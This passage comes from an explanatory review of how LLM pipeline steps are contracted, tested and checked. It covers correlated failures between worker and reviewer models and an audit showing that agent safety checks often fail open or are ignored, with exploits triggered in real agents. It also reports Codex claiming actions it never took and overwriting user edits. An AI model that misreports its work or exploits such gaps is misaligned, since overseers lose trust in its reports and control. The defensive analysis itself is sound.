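| 3 | 12 February fails (0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38) | 0.48 to 0.62 |

After three calls, the company knows that the rate on this invoice is below 90%. The limits hold with certainty for this model and prompt, so they need no confidence level. The check may read only the reply, but since the invoice is fixed, a programmer can write its issue date into the check.

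BEAVER also has three verdicts. A prompt is "safe" if the lower limit reaches the threshold, "risky" if the upper limit is below it, and "open" otherwise. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. On toxic text, with a threshold of 90%, BEAVER classified 281 of Gemma-3-12B's prompts as risky, one as safe and 18 as open. A sampling method classified 52 as risky and left 248 open, with more than three times as many model calls.

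This comparison does not show that BEAVER is better than ordinary sampling. The other method also computed guaranteed bounds, by adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it drew, so repeated replies did not tighten them. An ordinary test counts every run and accepts a small chance of error. After a few dozen runs, it could often show with 95% confidence that a prompt's pass rate was far below 90%.

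BEAVER also has practical limits. The number of possible replies grows quickly with length, so the tests capped replies at 16 or 32 tokens. Even with that cap, the insecure-code test left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. The method covers sampling at temperature 1 and requires the model's full token probabilities, which a company that calls a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

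A calculation for one prompt doesn't show how the step does on other prompts, either. To cover a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random and put a confidence interval around the share that BEAVER classified as risky. In their privacy test, a prompt was risky if the model would reveal a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky. The company can use token probabilities instead of repeated runs on each invoice, but it still has to sample invoices.

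### Severe failures, new inputs and changed models

Like the average pass rates in Song's example, a satisfaction rate can hide a severe failure, such as a payment of £12,480 instead of £1,248. The company can put the condition on the amount in a separate contract with a much higher threshold, but testing can't easily confirm a very high threshold. Twenty runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 consecutive passes, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For such conditions it is better to make the failure impossible, for example with a bank limit that blocks any payment above £5,000 until a person approves it.

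The rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the step is right on 98% of typed invoices and 60% of scanned ones. If 5% of invoices are scans, the average is 96.1%. If a large new supplier raises that share to 30%, the average drops to 86.6%, although the step hasn't changed. Reporting the two rates separately lets the company recalculate the average for a new mix. Recalculating doesn't help against an attacker, who can send only inputs on which the step fails. A test on known attacks, like the adversarial prompts in *BEAVER*, doesn't measure the rate for attacks that nobody has devised yet.

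An unannounced model update can also make a measured rate out of date, so Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to the model versions and mix of tasks in the test. This limit is necessary because a certificate from their betting test means only that the rate was above $p_0$ at some point during the test. In one trial, they fed in 340 failures in a row after a process had earned its certificate, and the certificate correctly remained valid. A company that displays the certificate as the current state of the step would therefore mislead its own staff.

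Testing again after an update can take many runs. AgentAssay's formula for comparing two versions requires 215 runs of each to detect a drop from 90% to 80% with 90% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even with that many runs, the method would detect the drop only about half the time. Its rule fails the new version only if the observed drop is at least 10 points, and a true drop of exactly 10 points often looks smaller in testing. The company can fix this by setting the required drop well below the one it wants to detect.

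Errors in the check affect all of these rates, because a test counts passes and not good replies. If $g$ is the share of good replies, $s$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-rejection rate, then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = g(1-f)+(1-g)(1-s)$$

Bhardwaj instead suggests multiplying the probability that the agent is correct by the probability that the evaluator is correct. This product leaves out bad replies that the evaluator accepts. For example, if the agent is right 70% of the time and the evaluator approves everything, the evaluator is also right 70% of the time. The product is then 49%, but the pass rate is 100%.

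With the cheaper model from the earlier example, 70% of replies were good but 74.6% passed. If the company knows $s$ and $f$ from a labelled sample, it can work backwards:

$$g = \frac{\text{observed pass rate}-(1-s)}{s-f}$$

With $s=0.8$ and $f=0.02$, this recovers the 70%. Without the correction, more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A check that rejects 10% of good replies and catches every bad one would pass even a perfect step only 90% of the time, so no number of runs would show that the step meets a 95% threshold.

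## What a chain of passing steps supports

A payment that depends on several model steps can be wrong even when every step has passed its contract. Suppose the company splits the invoice work into four steps. The first reads the invoice, the second matches it to a purchase order, the third finds the vendor's record in the company's database, and the fourth writes the payment instruction. Ordinary code then sends the money.

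### How one contract supplies the next

Designers of agent contracts join steps as Hoare joined commands, with one step's postcondition supplying the next one's precondition. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues give four conditions for joining two steps:

1. The second step accepts the type of output that the first produces.
2. The first step's postcondition, together with any condition on the handoff, implies the second step's precondition.
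3. The first step may not do anything that the second step's rules forbid.
4. If the first step repairs a violation, the repaired output still meets the second step's precondition.

The first condition can hold when the second does not. If the reading step returns an amount in pounds and the payment code expects pence, both still declare a number greater than zero, but Harrow Paper receives £12.48 instead of £1,248.

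A missing condition is harder to notice. The payment code should run only if the company has not already paid the invoice, but the reading step's five conditions do not cover this. If each programmer assumes that another step checks it, all four steps can pass and the company pays twice.

A chain can also carry an accepted error forward. A due date of 20 December met all five conditions, although the invoice was due on 2 December. If the later steps check their work only against the record they received, they can all meet their contracts while the company pays late. A later check catches such an error only if it compares the record with the invoice.

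### Fields that change after the check

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that goes wrong between two checks. A gateway approves a transfer to the alias "merchant 9". An adapter, which translates the request for the bank, then replaces the alias with an account number. A faulty or compromised adapter can insert an attacker's account instead. A list of permitted operations does not catch this, because the operation is still a transfer. The adapter's digital signature shows only that the adapter produced the request. If the system issues its permit after the adapter has run, the permit authorises the attacker's version.

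Some changes must be allowed, since the bank needs the account number. In Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, each component's contract therefore states what the component requires from earlier ones, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must preserve, and which it may change and how. After each component runs, Continuity checks which fields changed. For a permitted change, it requires a signed record from a trusted directory that links the old value to the new one. A component's guarantees become available to later components only if all its checks succeed.

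The software checks again immediately before the payment. It tests whether the request is the one that was approved, whether the permission is still valid, and whether anyone has already used the permit. In the invoice pipeline, the third step could replace "Harrow Paper Ltd" with an account number only if the vendor database confirmed that the two matched, and no step could change the amount.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work, with 20 variants of each fault in each area, for a total of 2,560 cases. Continuity prevented harmful actions in all of them and completed all 700 legitimate tasks. The best of six partial systems, which checked the request at the gateway and tied the permit to the final request but did not check what happened in between, allowed harm in 65.6% of cases. Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the partial systems, and no language model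 took part, so the test shows that the software enforces its rules but does not measure how often real attacks would succeed.

Continuity also does not show that a value was right to begin with. If the reading step returns 1284.00 and the value passes that step's contract, the software will deliver 1284.00 to the bank unchanged, even if the amount is wrong.

A check can go out of date even if no field changes. The company might remove Harrow Paper from the approved list after the third step has run, or a clerk might pay the invoice by hand. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found that 56 of 66 agent tasks with at least two tool calls relied on data staying the same between when the agent read it and when it used it. They counted these from the reference solutions, so the figure measures how common the reliance is, not how often it causes harm. In one of their test environments,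 combining the check and the action into a single tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. For payments, a database transaction that locks the invoice record could stop the company's own software from paying twice, but it could not stop a clerk from also paying through the bank's website.

A program cannot test every condition early. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care-home robot. Software can check before the robot moves that its plan respects residents' rest hours. But it needs current information to tell whether a room is open, and it can detect an imminent collision only while the robot is moving. They conclude that one early check can't make such an agent safe, and that each later check should build on what the earlier ones guaranteed.

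### Multiplying the steps' rates

Suppose each of the four steps meets its contract on 90% of invoices. If their failures are independent, all four pass on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of invoices. The first *Agent Behavioral Contracts* paper multiplies the steps' rates in the same way but includes the rate at which each handoff works. It assumes that once a handoff has worked, the second step's chance of success does not depend on how the first step went.

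Without that assumption, the four rates determine only a range. If $p_i$ is the rate of step $i$ and there are $m$ steps, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i-(m-1)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all pass})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

Suppose each of four steps fails on 10 out of 100 invoices. If they all fail on the same 10, 90 invoices get through, and if they each fail on a different 10, 60 do. The share of invoices that pass every step can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If each step passes 75% of invoices, multiplying the four rates gives 32%, but the true share could be as low as zero, because four separate sets of 25 failures cover all 100 invoices.

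The company can avoid the assumption by measuring each step only on invoices that passed all the earlier steps. The product of these conditional rates is exactly the rate for the whole chain:

$$P(\text{all pass}) = p_1 \cdot p_{2\mid 1}\cdot p_{3\mid 1,2}\cdot p_{4\mid 1,2,3}$$

The third step's rate on clean, hand-written records is not one of these factors, because in the pipeline that step receives records written by two other model steps.

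These rates count passes, while *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, gives a limit for accepted errors. If each step accepts a wrong reply with probability at most $q$ when everything before it was right, a chain of $n$ steps contains an accepted error with probability at most $nq$. The steps don't have to be independent. If all four invoice steps had the 1.06% accepted-error rate from the earlier table, the limit would be about 4%.

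If $q$ is the same at every point in the chain, the probability of at least one error is exactly $1-(1-q)^n$. Zhao and colleagues tested this on unchecked chains of 16 arithmetic steps. With GPT-6 Astra's error rate of 4.9% per step, the formula predicted that 44.8% of chains would be fully correct, and 51 of 100 were. The prediction was good even though the error rate varied sharply within a calculation.

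### Why shared failures help a chain and hurt a review

When two steps tend to fail on the same inputs, the effect depends on what the second step is for. Let $c$ be the covariance of the two steps' results, which is positive if they tend to fail together and zero if they are independent. Then

$$P(\text{both pass}) = p_1p_2 + c, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)+c$$

In a chain where both steps must succeed, a positive $c$ raises the chain's success rate above the product of the two steps' success rates. But if the second step reviews the first, an error gets through only when both fail, and a positive $c$ makes that more likely.

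Two steps can have a positive $c$ even if they use different models. Suppose each step is right on 98% of typed invoices and 60% of scans, and 5% of invoices are scans. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of invoice, both succeed on 93.0% of all invoices, compared with 92.4% from multiplying their average success rates. Both fail on 0.84%, compared with 0.15% from multiplying their average failure rates. A chain of the two steps therefore does slightly better than the product predicts, but if one step reviews the other, more than five times as many errors get through as predicted.

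The chance that at least one layer fails is easy to confuse with the chance that they all fail. Bensalem and colleagues write that when layers share a model, assuming independence overestimates "the joint failure probability". This is true of the chance that at least one layer fails, but assuming independence underestimates the chance that they all fail.

### How often two agents fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in 18,000 missions, each shared by two agents. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent always used Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, and handed its work to the second. The researchers varied the second agent's model and ran 6,000 missions with each model. They used ordinary code to check whether each agent had met its contract. They registered the hypotheses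 and the main analysis in advance.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed, as share of missions where either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

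When the same model filled both roles, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their individual success rates gives 38.1%. Both failed on 36.3%, whereas multiplying their failure rates gives 14.6%. The two gaps are equal, at about 21.6 percentage points, as the formulas imply.

Changing the second agent's model weakened the association significantly. Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses. In the last column, shared failure is lower with Ministral, from the same vendor, than with Gemma, from a different one, because Ministral failed alone on 757 missions. Those failures lower the overlap without making Ministral's other failures any less related to the first agent's. The odds ratio, which compares the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed and when it has not, is less affected by such differences.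 It was about 780 with the same model, 130 with Ministral and 110 with Gemma, and the difference between Ministral and Gemma was not significant.

A company choosing a reviewer needs to know how often the second agent fails when the first has failed, which can be calculated from the same counts. That rate was 92% when both agents used the same model, 97% when the second used Ministral and 87% when it used Gemma. Ministral's failures were less closely associated with the first agent's, but it was a weaker model and succeeded on fewer of the missions that the first agent failed.

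The handoff explains some of the overlap, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder, but not all of it, because smaller tests with agents that never saw each other's work had similar results. The experiment used only one replacement model from each vendor, so it cannot separate the effect of a model's identity from that of its ability. With the stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, failures were much rarer, but the second agent failed on all 33 missions where Grok did.

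To see what the overlap could mean for a review, suppose a worker and a reviewer each fail on 10% of invoices. If they are independent, both fail on 1%. If $x$ is the share on which both fail and the overlap is 90%, then

$$\frac{x}{0.1+0.1-x}=0.9, \qquad x = \frac{0.18}{1.9} \approx 9.5\%$$

Out of 1,000 invoices, the worker gets 100 wrong. An independent reviewer would miss 10 of these, but this reviewer's errors overlap with the worker's, so it would miss about 95. If the same two steps formed a chain in which both had to succeed, the overlap would raise the chain's success rate from 81% to 89.5%.

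The overlap depends on how often the agents fail, so a figure measured at failure rates near 40% may not apply at 10%. Using the measured odds ratio instead gives 9.0%, which is hardly better for the company. The larger uncertainty is that the experiment scored each agent on its own contract and did not measure how many of a worker's errors a reviewer finds.

### Choosing a different reviewer

Studies of actual reviewing also suggest using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested open models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

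Some checkers accept wrong answers from every model, so a high acceptance rate for their own mistakes does not by itself show a bias toward their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) controlled for this with questions about medical images. Each model judged the same wrong answers from six models without being told which model had written them. Judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers after the study adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

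*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) measured the value of a second review on 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. The counts are rough because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand.

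The evidence on vendors is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Bhardwaj and colleagues' null result is weak evidence against that finding because it comes from a single pair of replacement models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and found that using different families lowered the correlation of their errors but left a shared blind spot. The company should therefore measure how many of the worker's actual errors each candidate reviewer catches, and give the reviewer the original invoice. Code can do some checks, such as summing the line items, without sharing a model's misreadings.

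### A lower limit without independence

The 60% lower limit for the four-step chain is so low because the separate pass rates don't show whether the steps fail on the same invoices. Suppose the company also finds that any two steps both pass on 88% of invoices. The first step passes on 90 of every 100 invoices, and each of the other three fails on 2 of those 90, so at least 84 of the 100 pass all four steps.

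One of Bensalem and colleagues' lower bounds on the success rate of their three layers adds the joint failure rates of all three pairs to the basic limit. This is wrong when all three layers can fail together. If they all fail on the same 10% of inputs, the basic limit is 70% and the pairs add 30 points, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, although the actual success rate is 90%.

Fitting a standard statistical model to the pairwise data is also risky. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which three steps each pass 60% of the time and each pair passes together 46.5% of the time. A common model of dependence, the Gaussian copula, predicts that all three pass 39.2% of the time, but the pairwise data are consistent with any rate from 33.0% to 46.5%. When they simulated a true rate of 33.0%, the 95% lower limit calculated from the fitted model was valid in 36% of simulations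 with 250 missions and in only 1% with 2,000. More data made this worse because the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

Their certificate avoids this by considering every possible pattern of dependence between steps. It starts from the measured pass rates of single steps and the rates at which groups of steps pass together, and puts a confidence interval around each. A linear program then finds the lowest probability that all steps pass under any joint distribution that fits these intervals. With $m$ steps there are $2^m$ combinations of pass and fail, so the method works for short chains but not for one with fifty steps.

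The certificate was tested on four agents that used the same model, over 717 missions. All four agents passed on 53.3% of the missions. The certificate gave a lower limit of 24.6% for this figure, based on the pass rates for single agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the limit to 41.2%.

These agents had all worked on the same missions, so one could also count directly how often all four passed. An ordinary confidence interval on that count gives a lower limit of about 50%. If the company can run its whole chain on a sample of invoices, it should count complete successes in the same way. The certificate is useful when the company has tested parts of the chain together but never the whole chain.

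## Whether deployed systems check what they need to

The invoice company can design its contracts before it writes any code, but most agents in use were built without such a plan, and their checks may not cover what each step needs. Weng and colleagues, whose figures on where replies go appeared earlier, tested this on all 496 steps in the 40 open-source agents they studied. Code checks run both before and after the model call in 82% of steps, but only 5.3% of steps meet every condition they need.

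### Working out what a step should check

Source code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace in it. Someone who reads the code first may also overlook whatever its programmers overlooked. Weng and colleagues therefore reconstructed two contracts for each step, the one it needs and the one its code enforces. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did this work separately:

1. The first agent read the code and described what the step must achieve, leaving out how the code achieves it.
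2. The second received only this description and derived the conditions that the step needs.
3. The third received only the code and listed the conditions that it enforces.
4. The fourth compared the two lists and gave each expected condition a verdict.

For the invoice step, the description might say that the company uses the reply to pay approved vendors. The second agent could then derive that the vendor must be on the approved list, even if no code tests this. The agent kept a condition only if it could describe a failure that would occur without the condition, the condition rejected no legitimate output, and no other condition implied it.

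Two people independently reviewed the agents' work, and a third settled their disagreements. They checked every expected condition and every verdict, and samples from the two largest tasks. The people who reviewed the expected conditions had no access to the code either.

The table shows the verdicts on the 2,699 expected conditions. The examples are invented and concern the approved list.

| Verdict | Example | Share of expected conditions |
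|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Code checks every vendor against the list before payment | 37% |
| Partial | Code checks scanned invoices but not emailed ones | 39% |
| Misplaced | Only the prompt mentions the list | 4% |
| Missing | Nothing mentions the list | 15% |
| Conflicting | Code treats the vendor as approved if the lookup fails | 5% |

The last four rows add up to 63%, the study's main figure for the share of expected conditions that are unmet. Most of these are partial, meaning the program tests the property only for some values or on some paths. If partial checks counted as met, the unmet share would be 24%.

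The 5.3% figure (26 of 492 steps) is low partly because a step fails if it misses even one expected condition, and steps have about five and a half on average. The median is more informative but also poor, with half of the steps meeting a third of their conditions or fewer.

### Requested, checked or made impossible

The study's three levels of assurance help explain how programs can have so many checks and still fall short. Of the 5,017 conditions the programs impose, they check 70.5% in code, make 7.6% impossible to violate by withholding the capability the model would need, and only ask for the rest in the prompt.

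Code could easily test some of the conditions that are stated only in the prompt. Across 27 systems, Weng and colleagues counted 268 conditions on the form of the output that appear only in the prompt. In TradingAgents, for example, the market analyst's prompt requires it to choose at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

Programs rarely withhold capabilities, even where the expected contract calls for it. Of the conditions that should be impossible to violate, programs make 25% impossible to violate, use a code check instead for 40%, and rely on a line in the prompt for 8%.

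Programs check 97% of the postconditions they impose in code, but 72% of the postconditions they need are unmet, compared with 62% of preconditions and 47% of conditions on the request. Much of the code that runs after a call keeps the program working without evaluating the answer, either by extracting the usable part of the reply (557 conditions) or by handling errors and retries (479). Only 114 conditions test whether a value is in an allowed list or range.

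Riskier steps are hardly better protected. Among steps whose output can determine the program's next action or be run as code, 91% have checks before and after the call, but only 5.8% meet their whole contract.

### How the checks fall short

STORM's test of a user's topic, described earlier, is a good example of a check that exists but accepts too much. In simplified form, the code is:

```python
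if response.startswith("No"):
    return "Rejected"
return "Approved"
```

The code even approves the topic when the model refuses to answer, for example with "I can't help with that." A model is probably most likely to refuse when the topic is inappropriate, so the check may fail on the topics it is meant to block. STORM does reject the topic if the model call raises an error. A safer version would approve the topic only if the reply is "Yes.", perhaps ignoring capitals and punctuation.

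Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can answer allow, deny or ask the user. The code can return a verdict in six places, and in five of them it allows the call, including when the reply is empty, when it cannot parse the reply and when the request to the model fails. Two later guards would block the call if the check raised an error, but these failures don't trigger them because the check returns an ordinary "allow" instead. A separate verdict for "could not check" would have let those guards block the call.

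JARVIS, a general assistant, has a model choose tools for a task from a list of candidates, but its code does not check that the choice is on the list. In one test where the list was empty, the model invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and JARVIS used them in all five runs. This is the same mistake as naming another vendor's real invoice in the earlier example, and the same check would catch it.

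A program can also ignore a check's correct result. Skyvern, which operates web browsers, has a policy engine that denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never reads the decision. Other checks work on only one code path. SWE-agent, a coding agent, permits one action per reply but enforces this only when the model uses a particular reply format.

### What happened when the gaps met real replies

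A gap is a security problem only if a bad value can pass through it and the program then acts on that value. Weng and colleagues examined all 1,697 gaps by hand and excluded 1,407. The largest excluded group, 716 gaps, arose before there was a reply and did not affect how the program used it. In another 303 cases, other checks stopped the bad value. The 290 gaps they did not exclude (17% of the total) were technically exploitable.

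Even an exploitable gap may contribute little to the harm. For example, a program that runs harmful code from a reply may also fail to test whether the reply is empty. That missing test is a gap on the same output, but adding it would not stop the attack. The team therefore worked out how enforcing each missing condition would affect the attack, and found that it would break the attack for 48 gaps and narrow it for 66, or 114 in total.

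| What goes wrong | Gaps | Exploitable | Enforcing the condition would break or narrow the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't check the inputs to the call | 330 | 7 | 3 |
| The model has more tools or rights than it needs | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| The prompt leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | 9 | 8 |
| The request alters the input or mixes it with instructions | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| Code checks only part of the format | 249 | 72 | 11 |
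| Code accepts the content unchecked | 253 | 81 | 20 |
| Code fails open on an invalid reply | 146 | 23 | 1 |
| Code runs an action that it never offered | 138 | 26 | 23 |
| Only the prompt states a condition that code should check | 43 | 14 | 2 |
| The check covers only some paths | 101 | 30 | 23 |
| Other | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Checking whether an action was among those offered is the most promising repair in this table. It would help in 23 of the 26 exploitable cases, and ordinary code can do it. Failing open seems less important than the paper's discussion suggests, since fixing it would have helped in only one of 23 cases. That count may be too low for companies that use optional protections, because the screening excluded gaps that appear only under non-default settings. It probably left out Gemini CLI's policy check, which anyone who turns it on relies on.

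The 114 gaps come from 60 underlying faults, which the paper calls mechanisms. Of these, 38 need an attacker, 5 need only a mistake by the model, and 17 can happen either way. Weng and colleagues first passed the predicted bad value to each program's real code. Then, where the value had to come from a model, they tested whether a real model would produce it. They triggered 38 of the 60 mechanisms, including two that needed no model.

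A mechanism that did not trigger may still be unsafe. In 15 of the 22 such cases, the model or its provider's safety software declined to produce the bad value, so the program might be vulnerable with a different model. A refusal can itself cause harm. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs a reply as Python if it contains a certain marker. In one test, the model mentioned the marker while refusing an attacker's request, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

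The team then wrote a small fix, from 1 to 366 lines long, for each of the 38 triggered mechanisms. The fixes stopped the original exploit in every case and a variant of it in 35. They closed 23 mechanisms completely. Closing some of the other 15 requires a judgement about meaning that a fixed pattern can't make, and closing others requires stronger isolation than a patch can add. Three of the fixes only labelled untrusted text in the prompt, and these were unreliable, since one removed the effect, one changed nothing, and the third had no effect to remove.

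There is less evidence that the fixes don't break normal use. Existing unit tests passed for the 19 mechanisms where the team could run them offline, but those tests may not include the unusual but good replies that a new check would reject.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The expected contract is a reconstruction, and a different team would probably derive a somewhat different one. Three of the paper's authors reviewed conditions that a model had proposed, instead of writing their own, and approved nearly all of them. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.95. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, was only 0.60, which the paper attributes to the scarcity of rejections. The reviewers' agreement shows that they found the conditions reasonable, which is weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the same conditions themselves.

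The first agent also had to read the code, so its descriptions could have copied some of the code's choices. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and leaving them out changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. Such copying would tend to hide gaps, because the expected contract would resemble the code. The more serious worry is that the expected contracts demand too much. Of all the gaps, 716 (42%) made no difference to how the program used the reply, and a practical programmer might reasonably leave many of them unfixed.

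On the other hand, 17% underestimates the share of gaps that matter, because the screening excluded any gap whose only effect was a failed run or a lower-quality result. If the invoice step returned the wrong due date, the company would pay late, but this might well count as a quality problem and be excluded. No second person independently reviewed the screening.

The trigger tests used one model, deepseek-v4-flash, with up to ten wordings for each attack. They show that a mechanism can trigger, but not how often it would trigger in normal use with each system's own model. The study covers only popular open-source agents, each at a single version.

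### Evidence from bug reports and security audits

Users' bug reports support the finding that form is easier to check than content. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 reports in which a particular model reply led the surrounding program to fail. The reports came from Codex and Gemini CLI, which are also in Weng's sample, and from the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. The largest group, 108 reports, described silent errors, where the result was wrong but nothing signalled a problem. Of the 67 failures in which the model had ignored an instruction, 54 were silent, because the reply was still well formed.

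In one case, Codex reported that it had started a program and inspected its network traffic. It had no access to the necessary tools, and its log contained no calls to them. A contract could have caught this by comparing the claimed actions with the log. Silent errors are probably more common than these reports suggest, since users can report only the ones they notice.

The same study suggests that getting a fix adopted can be harder than writing one. Users proposed a code change or blamed the surrounding program in 168 of the 255 reports, but developers merged a code fix in only 62 and blamed the model in 39. After Codex overwrote a user's edits, the user suggested checking whether a file had changed before modifying it. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

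Some of the merged fixes made checks more lenient. For instance, LangChain's parser for yes-or-no answers now accepts "Not relevant (NO)". This is sensible if the program still rejects replies it cannot interpret. Failing to reject them can cause problems, as it did in STORM.

In *AgentLens*, a separate security audit, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirm that such weaknesses can be exploited in practice. They examined five popular agents, including three from Weng's sample (Aider, Goose and Cline), and found 44 vulnerabilities, all of which they triggered in a running agent. Twelve have identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws.

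Many of the underlying flaws are familiar. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories for software related to language models. The largest group concerned injection, where a program treats untrusted text as code or commands. The study found no kind of coding weakness specific to language models. This fits the success of small code fixes in Weng's tests, because programmers already know how to restrict what a program will execute.

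### People and restricted access as a second line of defence

Teams that deploy agents often rely on people to catch errors that code misses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams with agents in production or pilot use between July and October 2025. Of the 31 teams that described how they evaluate outputs, 74% used people, 52% used language-model judges and 42% used rules. In a larger group of 60, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

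This seems to conflict with the finding that 71% of outputs take effect without a user seeing them first. Both can be true, because a person who approves the final result of a ten-step run may see none of the intermediate replies. The samples also differ. Most of the production teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had built their own systems, and several limited possible damage by giving agents read-only access or by testing changes in isolation first. Weng's figures may therefore overstate the danger in such companies, although Pan and colleagues' survey relies on self-reports and drew partly on the researchers' own contacts.

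Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar pattern in almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from the text of the requests, so the figures miss any protection elsewhere in a customer's system. The 80% figure, like Weng's 82%, measures only whether a safeguard exists. Skyvern's policy engine would count as one, although the program ignores its decisions.

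Human oversight is also less common on complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, its coding agent, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching. But an interruption can come too late for an action that takes effect immediately, such as a payment.

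A company that lets software approve actions can at least test that software as it runs in production. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it tests its approval check through its production code, including cases where the check's reply cannot be parsed. It also repeats each case. If the check allows an action six times and blocks it four times, Cursor usually concludes that the policy or prompt is too vague and tightens it. Testing Gemini CLI's policy check this way, with empty and malformed replies included, would have shown that it allowed the call in those cases.
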